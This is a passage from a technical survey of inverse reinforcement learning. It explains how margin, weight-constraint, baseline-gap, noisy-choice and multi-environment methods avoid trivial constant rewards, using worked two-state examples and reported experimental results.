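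| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 1 | x + y |
| Always switch | 1 | 1 | x + y |
| Go to A and remain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5x + 0.5y |
| Go to B and remain | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5x + 1.5y |

The algorithm builds up a list of policies. It starts with an arbitrary one and then looks for the weights under which the expert outscores everything on the list by the largest margin t:

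maximize t subject to w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(π) + t for every π on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy under the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats the search.

Zero weights satisfy the length limit, and so do weights that give a constant reward, but both give a margin of 0, so the algorithm doesn't choose them when other weights put the expert ahead. As the list grows, however, its policies imitate the expert better and the margin shrinks. The margin t equals the distance between the expert's feature expectations and the nearest mixture of the listed policies' feature expectations. The algorithm therefore stops when no allowed weights put the expert more than slightly ahead, and at that point zero weights do almost as well as any others.

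This does no harm to the stated aim. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their method need not recover the expert's reward, and they guarantee only performance. The output is a mixed policy, which draws one policy from the list at the start of a run and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, so its score lies within ε of the expert's for any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With k features, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the observer has recorded

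m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs. For the two-state example, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 7,000. Unlike the sample bound for the fixed-margin program, this one contains no β. An expert who is only slightly better than the alternatives, or no better at all, is just as easy to match.

"Always stay" is an example. Suppose the list starts with "go to A and remain". The best weights then favour B, and the algorithm adds "go to B and remain". No weights now score the expert above both policies, so t is 0 and the algorithm stops. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two listed policies gives one discounted visit to each state, the same as the expert. This imitation leaves its starting state in half of all runs, which the expert never does. Yet the two score the same under every state reward, so the method succeeds by its own standard without identifying any goal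 for the expert.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The algorithm used 15 features describing the lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. It ran for 30 iterations, after which they picked a policy by inspection. The algorithm reproduced each style, at least qualitatively. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a driver who avoided other cars and 0.234 for one who tried to hit them. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the collision weight was 0.009 and the middle-lane weight was 0.813. Abbeel and Ng note that these weights make sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee it.

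The choice of features also affects how much the expert has to demonstrate. In a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with a reward in roughly a tenth of them, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded runs. It needed even fewer when the researchers specified which regions carried a reward.

### Margins that grow with the loss

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted the reward itself, because a robot's route planner needs a map of costs. Their features describe the terrain, for instance its slope or vegetation, and may also depend on the action. They require the demonstrated policy to beat every other policy, by a margin that is larger for worse policies. To measure how bad a policy is, the analyst attaches a penalty of 0 or more to each state and action and adds up the discounted penalties the policy incurs. This sum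 is its loss L(π). With a single demonstration, the simplest version of the program is

minimize ζ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

subject to w·μ(expert) + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

The slack ζ (zeta) is the amount by which the expert may fall short of the required margins. The full version averages over several demonstrations, can weight them by length, and can square the slack.

The program allows zero weights, but they give every policy a score of 0, so the slack must cover the largest loss. A constant reward needs the same slack. The program penalizes this slack, and λ determines whether such a solution is still optimal.

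Suppose the expert policy is "go to A and remain", and the loss is the discounted number of steps on which a policy acts differently from the expert. "Go to B and remain" always acts differently, so its loss is 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" each have a loss of 1. When policies are compared by score, the slack is 2 − (x − y) if x − y is below 2, and 0 otherwise. For λ up to 1, the solution is x = 1, y = −1, with no slack. For larger λ, it is x = 1/λ, y = −1/λ. At λ = 10, the weights are 0.1 and −0.1 and the slack is 1.8.

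A heavy penalty thus pushes the weights towards zero, but here they never reach it, and the ranking of policies stays correct however heavy the penalty. The weights stay nonzero because the penalty is on their squared length, which is tiny near zero. With Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute values, the same program would return exactly zero for any λ above 1. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest penalizing the distance from weights the analyst believes in beforehand, in which case a heavy penalty makes the program return those weights whatever the expert did.

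For "always stay", the policy that always acts differently is "always switch". It has a loss of 2 and the same score as the expert under every state reward, so no weights can bring the slack below 2. Zero weights achieve that slack with no further penalty, so they are the solution for every positive λ. The learning algorithm starts from zero weights, finds the policy with the highest sum of score and loss, and moves the weights towards the features that the expert collects more of. Here it finds "always switch", which collects the same features as "always stay", so the weights never move. The observer can detect the failure from the slack, which remains equal to the largest loss.

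That signal depends on the loss. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues propose counting the states that the planner visits and the teacher did not. In the two-state example, "always stay" visits both states, because it starts in each of them half the time. Every policy then has a loss of 0, and zero weights satisfy all the constraints without slack.

Route planning also shows a limit of the argument against constant rewards. The fast search methods that robots use require every step to have a positive cost, so Ratliff and colleagues constrain all rewards to be negative. This still allows the same cost for every step, but when the route ends at a destination, such a cost favours shorter routes and so isn't trivial. In the model used so far, the destination would be a state with a reward of 0, so the reward would not be constant over all states. In one of their experiments, the planner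 learned from example routes on one part of a map either to keep to the road or to move under cover, and it did the same on another part of the map.

Ziebart and colleagues, who replaced the margin with a model of noisy choice, objected that often no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. The expert may make mistakes, for example. In the two-state example, an expert who chooses A as its next state 90% of the time and B otherwise makes 1.4 discounted visits to A and 0.6 to B. If x is greater than y, "go to A and remain" outscores this expert, and if y is greater than x, "go to B and remain" does, so only a constant reward makes the expert optimal.

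The slack partly answers the objection. If the loss counts each choice of B as a mistake, then for λ up to 0.9 the program returns the weights 1 and −1, as it did for the faultless expert. The slack of 0.2 equals the loss from the expert's own lapses. But if the expert instead chooses between A and B by tossing a coin at every step, and the loss stays the same, the program still returns 1 and −1 for λ up to 0.5. This expert shows no preference, so the preference for A comes entirely from the analyst's decision to count B as a mistake.

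### Weights that must add up to one

A simpler way to exclude zero weights is to fix their total. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require all weights to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. They describe learning as a game in which one player chooses a policy, possibly a mixed one, and the other chooses the weights. The first player wants the largest lead over the expert, and the second wants to keep that lead small:

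maximize over policies the minimum over weights of w·μ(policy) − w·μ(expert)

The first player can always match the expert, so the value of the game is never negative.

Like the earlier rule that absolute rewards add up to 1, this restriction excludes zero weights but still allows a constant reward, with weights of ½ for both A and B. When the expert is "always stay", these weights are the second player's only optimal choice, because under any others "go to A and remain" or "go to B and remain" would beat the expert. The algorithm starts with these weights, since it weights all features equally in the first round.

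Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes all-zero weights, but the zero reward may still be available. To express the same rewards as Abbeel and Ng, who allow negative weights, Syed and Schapire add the negative of each feature and one feature that is always 0. Putting all the weight on that last feature satisfies the requirement and gives the zero reward.

The requirement that weights be non-negative matters more, because it means the analyst already knows whether each feature is good or bad. The algorithm uses this knowledge to improve on the expert. Suppose the only feature is being at A. Its weight has to be 1, so the reward is fixed before anyone observes the expert. If the expert's policy is "always stay", it scores 1, while "go to A and remain" scores 1.5, so the algorithm recommends the latter. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that in such cases the algorithm's policy to some extent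 ignores the expert. Their algorithm can also run without an expert if the expert's feature expectations are set to 0. It then finds the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

This freedom helps an engineer who knows the task well but has a poor demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee means that an apprentice matching the expert's features performs nearly as well as the expert, so if the expert is poor, the apprentice will be too. The same freedom is a drawback for an observer who wants to learn what the expert is trying to achieve.

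### Beating a baseline

More recent methods first compute the feasible reward set and then choose from it the reward under which the expert most outscores one particular policy, the baseline. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* uses a policy that picks every action with equal probability, on the grounds that such a policy is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. Let d be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. The program is

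maximize r·(d(expert) − d(baseline)) over all rewards r in the estimated feasible set

Because the zero reward is feasible, the set is never empty and the program always has a solution.

For "always stay", the feasible state rewards are the constant ones. Each gives a gap of 0 over any baseline, so the program has nothing to select. If rewards may depend on the action, there is a solution. The method assigns a reward of 0 to every state-action pair that does not occur in the data, here the pairs that switch. The gap is then largest when staying earns the maximum of 1 in both states. With ample data, the program returns exactly the indicator reward of "always stay".

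Even a positive gap can leave part of the reward undetermined. For "go to A and remain", the expert and the random baseline each spend a quarter of their time moving from B to A, so the reward for that move cancels out of the gap and can take any value from −1 to 1. A different baseline would fix this problem.

The experiments in the 2024 paper used random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. In every state, the true reward was 1 for one action and 0.9 for the other, which is an indicator reward scaled by 0.1 and raised by 0.9. The expert took the better action with probability 0.52, so it earned 0.952 per step on average, barely more than the random baseline's 0.95. An expert that takes both actions in every state is exactly optimal only under a trivial reward, so the method relies on the analyst tolerating a small shortfall from optimality (and on sampling error).

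The researchers gave a third of the recorded runs to the baseline and repeated the experiment 200 times for each sample size. They measured how far the best policy under the learned reward was from the truly best policy. The linear programs generally came closer than a method that fits a model of noisy choice. The version with the smaller tolerance did better than the one with the larger tolerance, and adding human comparisons between pairs of runs improved the results.

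*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst sets a limit on how far each one may fall short of the optimum, and a reward is feasible if no demonstrator exceeds its limit. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which again leaves the constant reward in the feasible set. The program maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline that the analyst knows or assumes to be much worse.

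That assumption can determine which reward the program selects. Consider state rewards, with "always stay" as the only demonstrator and an allowed shortfall of 0.1. Some non-constant rewards are now feasible. Against the random baseline, the gap is still 0 for all of them, because the baseline and "always stay" both divide their time equally between A and B. Against "go to B and remain", the program selects a reward of 0.45 at A and 0.05 at B, and against "go to A and remain" it selects the reverse. The demonstrator does the same thing in all three cases. Assuming that going to B is worse than what the demonstrator does already means assuming that it prefers A.

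The paper offers another safeguard, a penalty that requires every action no demonstrator took to fall short of the best available value by at least δ. Any policy is then worse than optimal by at least δ times the share of time it spends on unobserved actions, minus the smallest shortfall the analyst allowed. This restores the margin between actions, but only for unobserved ones. If the demonstrators always stay, without error, no reward that depends only on the state meets this requirement for any positive δ. A reward that depends on the action, giving ½ for staying and 0 for switching, meets it for any δ up to 0.5. The penalty also treats actions the demonstrators avoided the same as actions the recordings happened to miss.

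The paper's experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that moved the agent elsewhere. In the first of two series, each demonstrator knew the right action at one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew all 20 and was optimal. In the second, each knew the right action at only one portal. The researchers recorded 100 runs per demonstrator, allowed each demonstrator a shortfall of 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the learned reward.

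| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Baseline gap | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Noisy-choice model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Baseline gap | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Noisy-choice model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The improvement in the third row is more striking because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure in every row, so the figures support the method only because maximizing the gap steers it away from such rewards.

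The second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic tasks that require between one and five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The researchers measured how often the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward gets 0.5 if ties count as half. The baseline-gap method scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. The noisy-choice model averaged 0.323, worse than a constant reward, because it learned to favour the placeholders that fill most of the demonstrations.

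The baseline answer in this experiment used the placeholder in every call. The demonstrators' mistake was also to use the placeholder, so their mistakes largely cancel out of the gap between the demonstrations and the baseline, leaving the correct calls. The researchers could construct this baseline because they knew which calls were mistakes.

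## Assuming noisy choice, so that a constant reward predicts random behaviour

An expert who usually goes to A but sometimes makes mistakes is exactly optimal only under a constant reward. Requiring a margin rules out that reward, but it also rules out the sensible explanation that the expert prefers A. Researchers can avoid this by assuming that the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones, without always taking the best. Under this assumption, a constant reward predicts that all actions are equally likely, because it makes them equally good, so it fits badly if the expert clearly favours some of them.

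### From rewards to probabilities

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey start from Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations and find two ambiguities. A policy can be optimal under many rewards (their example is the all-zero reward), and many policies can have the same feature expectations. To choose among the policies, they use the principle of maximum entropy, picking the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. The entropy of a distribution is minus the sum of p log p over its outcomes, and it is highest when the probabilities are as even as possible.

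In that distribution, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^(−cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features. The analyst adjusts the weights until the model's expected features equal the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such weights to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The features included the road type and number of lanes of each road segment. The fitted model recommended routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

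If outcomes are random, the entropy of a trajectory includes randomness that the agent didn't cause. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing this entropy biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and all rewards are equal. Maximizing trajectory entropy makes the agent gamble two-thirds of the time. Maximizing causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices given its state, makes it gamble half the time.

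In the causal version, the expert maximizes its discounted reward plus τ times its causal entropy, where the temperature τ (tau) says how much randomness is worth. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the solution. The formula for the action value Q stays the same, but the value of a state becomes a "soft" value:

V(s) = τ log (sum over actions of e^(Q(s, a)/τ))

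π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Every action has a positive probability. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and as the temperature approaches 0 the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this policy also maximizes ordinary reward subject to a limit on how far it may diverge from choosing actions uniformly at random.

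Economists use the same formulas in dynamic discrete choice models, where the agent always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, these models give the same choice probabilities as the noisy-choice model, so we can't tell from behaviour which one is right. Choices that look noisy may therefore be the best ones given shocks the analyst can't see.

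With two actions, the odds of one over the other are e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their soft action values. So the gap, which previously only had to be positive, now determines how often the expert takes each action. In the two-state example, with reward x at A and y at B, the gap is again (x − y)/2, so from either state the odds of choosing A next are e^((x − y)/(2τ)).

### What a constant reward predicts

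Under a constant reward c, both actions in the two-state example lead to states of equal soft value, so the agent stays or switches with probability ½ each. The probabilities are the same under every trivial reward, including the earlier 0, 1, −1 and −2, because shaping doesn't change them.

Suppose an observer sees 20 choices, of which 18 are "stay". The constant reward gives this sequence a probability of 0.5 to the power 20. A reward that predicts staying 90% of the time makes the sequence about 1,570 times as likely, so the observer needs no separate rule against constant rewards.

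Under noisy choice, an indifferent agent is assumed to choose evenly among its actions, whereas before it could behave in any way. An agent that doesn't care where it is but stays out of habit violates this assumption, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes staying.

The meaning of "evenly" also depends on the list of actions. If the analyst splits "stay" into two actions with the same effect, the constant reward predicts staying two-thirds of the time. And if some states offer more actions than others, a constant reward no longer predicts even choice. Suppose one action leads to a state where two actions are always available, and another leads to a state where only one is. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 0 everywhere, the first state has a soft value of 2τ log 2 and the second has 0. The odds of choosing the action that leads to the first state are therefore 2 to 1 at any temperature,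 because the model assigns a higher value to states with more available actions even when the rewards are equal.

A constant reward can also be the best fit to behaviour that is far from random. Suppose the expert's policy is "always stay" and the features are the two states, A and B. An agent that tosses a coin at every step then has the same feature expectations as the expert and the highest possible entropy. The method therefore gives A and B equal weights, which makes the reward constant. The observer can detect the failure from the likelihood, because each of the expert's choices has a probability of only ½ under the model.

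### An expert who never errs

For "go to A and remain" with τ = 1, a state reward predicts that the expert chooses A with probability p only if x − y = 2 log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is 4.4 for p = 0.9, 9.2 for p = 0.99 and 13.8 for p = 0.999. If the expert always chooses A, every increase in x − y improves the fit, so no finite reward fits best.

The analyst has to stop this growth by bounding or penalizing the rewards, as before. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit is x = 1, y = −1, the same reward that Ng and Russell's program gave for small λ. It predicts that the expert goes to A only 73% of the time. The analyst can instead maximize the average log-likelihood per choice minus κ(|x| + |y|), for a chosen penalty κ (kappa). Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 − 2κ. With κ = 0.05, the fitted model predicts that the expert errs one time in ten, though the expert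 never errs. With κ at 0.25 or above, the fitted reward is zero and the model predicts random choice.

Recent theoretical papers make similar assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) limits the length of the weight vector. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability.

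The temperature doesn't help determine the scale of the reward, because behaviour depends only on the ratio R/τ. An expert with a strong preference and a high temperature acts exactly like one with a weak preference and a low temperature. Most of this work sets τ to 1, which is a choice of units.

### The log-policy reward

Noisy choice deals with the reward that fits every policy. It does nothing about rewards written to fit one policy. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let

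R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s)

If the soft value V is 0 in every state, then Q equals R, and e^(Q/τ) equals π(a | s). These probabilities sum to 1 in each state, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V = 0 solves the soft value equations. Those equations have only one solution, so V must be 0. The model therefore predicts the policy e^(R/τ), which is π.

For an expert that stays 90% of the time in both states, with τ = 1, the log-policy reward is −0.105 for staying and −2.303 for switching. Adding 2.303 to both gives 2.197 and 0, which is 2.197 times the indicator reward of "always stay".

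*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this reward the "trivial optimum" of the fitting problem and starts estimation from it. The analyst estimates the expert's action probabilities, which any classification method can do, and takes their logarithms. Used as a reward, these logarithms already fit the behaviour as well as any reward can. The analyst then converts them into a reward that meets some further condition.

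Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result, that searching for the best reward of the form log π, where π is a policy, is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data by maximum likelihood. An observer who allows every reward of this form has therefore described the behaviour without explaining it.

More elaborate methods can give the same result. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu et al., 2017) trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier to tell the two apart. Kang shows that when the imitation is perfect and the classifier can do no better than guess, the classifier's learned score is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Splitting that score into a reward and a shaping term works only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact equilibrium.

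The claim "some finite reward makes this policy soft-optimal" has content by our test, because it is false of any policy that never takes some action. But no finite number of observations can show that a probability is exactly 0 rather than one in a million. Noisy choice also reverses the verdicts on our two agents. Among exact maximizers with rewards that may depend on the action, the coin-tosser had no non-trivial reward and "always stay" had one. Under noisy choice, the coin-tosser has a reward, though only a trivial one, and "always stay" has none.

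### Rewards that differ by shaping

The log-policy reward is one of many that fit. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V of the state, exactly one reward has V as its soft value and π as its soft-optimal policy:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) + τ log π(a | s)

This is the formula for the feasible set of an exactly optimal expert, with the penalty p(s, a) replaced by −τ log π(a | s). For an exactly optimal expert, the penalty for an avoided action could be any number from 0 upwards. With noisy choice and a given τ, the frequency of an action fixes its penalty, so the expert's mistakes give information about the reward. For example, an action taken 10% of the time has a penalty of 2.303 when τ is 1. In the two-state example, the feasible set for "always stay" had four dimensions. For an expert that stays 90% of the time, it has two once τ is given, and the two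 free numbers are the soft values of A and B.

Two rewards therefore produce the same noisy behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, before Cao and colleagues stated it for the entropy model.

To report a single reward, the analyst has to add a condition. Economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and declare its reward to be 0. With τ = 1, the soft value then satisfies an equation in which no other reward appears:

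V(s) = γ × (expected V after the anchor action) − log π(anchor | s)

The analyst solves it for V and then gets all the other rewards from the formula above. Another convention sets the average reward over the actions in each state to 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* and van der Laan and colleagues cover both conventions with one condition, which requires a weighted average of the rewards in each state to equal a number the analyst specifies. They prove that exactly one reward that fits the behaviour meets this condition.

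The table gives five rewards for an expert that chooses A as its next state 90% of the time, with γ = 0.5 and τ = 1.

| Convention | Stay at A | Leave A | Stay at B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy (V = 0) | −0.105 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −0.105 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | −4.394 | 0 | 4.394 |
| Switching earns 0 | 1.465 | 0 | −1.465 | 0 |
| Average of 0 in each state | 1.099 | −1.099 | −1.099 | 1.099 |
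| State reward, 0 at B | 4.394 | 4.394 | 0 | 0 |

All five rewards predict the same behaviour, but a reader might say from the second row that the agent enjoys leaving B, and from the last that it enjoys being at A.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true within one environment, but it also means the anchor adds no content, since every policy that had a reward before still has one. The 2025 paper acknowledges that if the agent doesn't choose in the assumed noisy way, the normalized reward is still well defined but may not be the one driving the agent's behaviour.

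The paper's experiments used a simulated environment in which one action earned 0, so the assumption about the anchor action was true. With 200 recorded runs, in which the anchor action made up 16% of the steps, the paper's method had a mean squared error of 0.91, against 2.60 for an earlier method that learns from the anchor steps alone. With 2,500 runs and a more common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70 respectively.

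Another experiment replaced the convention with a second sample, which recorded states and the rewards received there, but not the actions. This gave the average reward in each state. With 5,000 runs in that sample, the error fell to 0.21, from 0.44 with the anchor. The method requires someone to measure rewards, so the observer no longer infers them from behaviour alone.

### Comparisons that survive the choice of convention

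Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under all fitting rewards. In every row of the table, the value of "go to A and remain", averaged over the two starting states, is 4.394 higher than that of "go to B and remain". Under the log-policy reward, for example, the first policy receives −0.105 at each step and has a value of −0.211, while the second receives −2.303 and has a value of −4.605.

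An analyst who only wants to compare policies can therefore use the log-policy reward and skip normalization. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this to some changes in the agent's options, such as removing a treatment from a doctor's choices. The log-policy reward correctly predicts how the agent would then behave and how much value it would gain or lose compared with its present policy. A wrong temperature rescales all differences in value but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

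These results hold only if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are the same as when the observer watched the agent. Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that the "stay" button moves the agent and the "switch" button keeps it in place. Under the state reward in the last row, the agent adapts and still chooses A 90% of the time. Under the log-policy reward, the soft value is 0 in every state, wherever the buttons lead, so the agent presses the same buttons as before and ends up at B 90% of the time.

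The log-policy reward always describes an agent that acts out of habit, without considering where its actions lead. From the original observations, we cannot tell this agent from one that plans to be at A. According to Cao and colleagues, observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can show which kind it is.

### State rewards under noisy choice

Restricting rewards to depend only on the state gives the model content that data can test. Since both actions then earn the same reward, the log odds of staying in the two-state example with τ = 1 are

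- at A, 0.5 × (V(A) − V(B))
- at B, 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A))

The gain from staying rather than moving at A is the negative of the gain at B, so the odds of staying at A are the reciprocal of the odds of staying at B. If the agent stays at A with probability 0.9, it must stay at B with probability 0.1. The chance that the next state is A is therefore the same from both states. An expert that stays with probability 0.9 in both states has odds of 9 in each, but the model requires odds of 1/9 at B when the odds at A are 9, so no state reward fits this expert at any temperature.

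Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a state reward exists for a policy exactly when a set of linear equations for V has a solution. A problem with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) such equations, one for each state and each action other than a reference action, but only n unknowns, so for most policies there is no solution. Observed action frequencies would never satisfy the equations exactly, even if the agent had a state reward, so the observer has to judge how far they are from doing so.

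Suppose the expert makes 100 choices in each state and stays 90 times in both. The best-fitting state reward is constant and predicts staying half the time. A model that predicts staying 90% of the time makes the data about 10³² times as likely, so the observer can reject the constant reward. If the expert stayed 52 times out of 100 in each state, a model that predicts 52% would make the data only about 1.2 times as likely, and the observer could not reject the constant reward.

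Even when a state reward fits, it can be ambiguous by more than a constant. Suppose every action in one group of states leads to a second group, and the agent can reach the second group only from the first. Adding c to the rewards in the first group and subtracting c/γ from those in the second leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, because the two amounts cancel after discounting. This cannot happen in the two-state example, because the agent can choose either state next. There, the observed odds determine x − y once τ is fixed.

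As with exact maximizers, the result depends on what counts as a state. If the state also records the agent's last action, a state reward of 4.394 for having just stayed and 0 for having just switched exactly fits the expert that stays 90% of the time.

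## Observing the same agent in several environments

In a single environment, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the requirements discussed so far select one by a rule. An observer who can change the environment can instead watch the agent again and discard the rewards that no longer fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, works out how far this can narrow the set of possible rewards when the reward depends only on the state and the agent maximizes it exactly.

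### Ambiguity that more environments remove

Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states. Two non-constant state rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 therefore differ only in unit and zero point. No experiment can distinguish them, an ambiguity Amin and Singh call representational. They remove it by convention, rescaling every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1 and writing every constant reward as 0.

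Experimental ambiguity is uncertainty about the reward that can be removed by observing the agent in another environment. In one example maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may carry a reward, or another square y may carry a smaller one, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives the observer some idea of the relative sizes of the two rewards.

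The constant reward fits the agent's behavior in any number of mazes, so observing more mazes doesn't resolve the earlier dilemma. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would still misjudge the agent that wants x.

Amin and Singh therefore redefine success so that an algorithm must return an equivalent reward for every agent with a non-constant reward, but may return anything if the agent's reward is constant. They add in a footnote that, in practice, people usually want to explain an agent they already believe has a goal.

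### Refuting a non-constant reward

Observations can refute every reward except the constant ones. Suppose the agent in the two-state example follows "go to A and remain". As before, a state reward of x at A and y at B explains this only if x ≥ y. The observer then changes the environment so that switching succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while staying always works. In this environment, the agent tries to switch at A and stays at B.

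Under the new policy the visit vector is (−2/3, 2/3) in both states, so the policy is optimal only if y ≥ x. Together the two conditions give x = y. Some non-constant state reward fits each policy separately, but none fits both. An agent that preferred A would still have gone there in the second environment, but more slowly.

If rewards may depend on the action, one reward does fit both policies:

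| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at A | 5 |
| Switch at A | 7 |
| Stay at B | 2 |
| Switch at B | 0 |

In the first environment, staying at A is worth 10 and switching once is worth 9.5, while at B switching is worth 5 and staying once is worth 4.5. In the second, switching at A is worth about 10.67 and staying once about 10.33, while at B staying is worth 4 and switching once about 3.67. Each policy is strictly optimal in its environment. The agent gets a reward for trying to leave A, and when switching is unreliable it can collect that reward repeatedly without ending up at B.

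Some behaviour across two environments cannot be explained by any non-constant reward, even one that depends on the action. Suppose the agent always stays in the first environment and always tries to switch in the second. Write R(stay) for the sum of the two rewards for staying, one at A and one at B, and R(switch) for the same sum for switching. Adding the optimality conditions for the two states gives R(stay) ≥ R(switch) in the first environment and R(switch) ≥ R(stay) in the second. The sums must then be equal, so every condition must hold with equality, and solving them leaves only the constant rewards. An indicator reward can explain either policy in its own environment, but it fails in the other. Observing a second environment therefore makes it possible to refute the claim that the agent has a non-constant reward.

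### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely can find any non-constant reward on d states to within ε, on the scale from 0 to 1. Their two-stage algorithm uses a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε).

The experimenter first looks for the best and worst states. To find the best, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or switch to that state's partner, as in the two-state example. If the agent stays at s, then s is at least as good as its partner. One environment tests up to d/2 pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.

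The algorithm then compares every other state with the best and worst states. In each one, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the state is worth at most 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α separately for each state, so each new environment halves the uncertainty about all of them. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, both stages together take about 20 environments.

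The reported reward always gives 1 to one state and 0 to another, so it is never constant. Even an agent that tosses a coin at every step is therefore assigned a goal. The definition of success permits this, but an observer who wants to know whether the agent has a goal should check that the reported reward fits all the recorded behaviour.

Most experimenters can't change an environment arbitrarily, for example by letting an agent move from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner in a single step. For a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which chooses the environment whose least informative outcome would remove the largest volume of candidate rewards. The constant rewards always remain among the candidates, but they don't affect the choice because they form a line, which has no volume when there is more than one state.

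They tested an approximation of this rule on 10 × 10 grids in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations. The results below are for an observer who saw the agent's full policy in each maze.

| Method | Mazes | Error |
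|---|---|---|
| Best single-maze result | 1 | above 5 |
| Best of two random ways of choosing mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

For the first row, they tried 100 random mazes with ten penalties each. A constant reward of 5 on every square, which attributes no goal to the agent, would have an error of exactly 5. The best single-maze result had a larger error.

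Observing the agent in more mazes did not remove the need to guard against the zero reward. The researchers chose among the remaining candidates with a version of Ng and Russell's linear program, which began to return the zero reward once the size penalty λ reached about 1. They set λ to 0.5.

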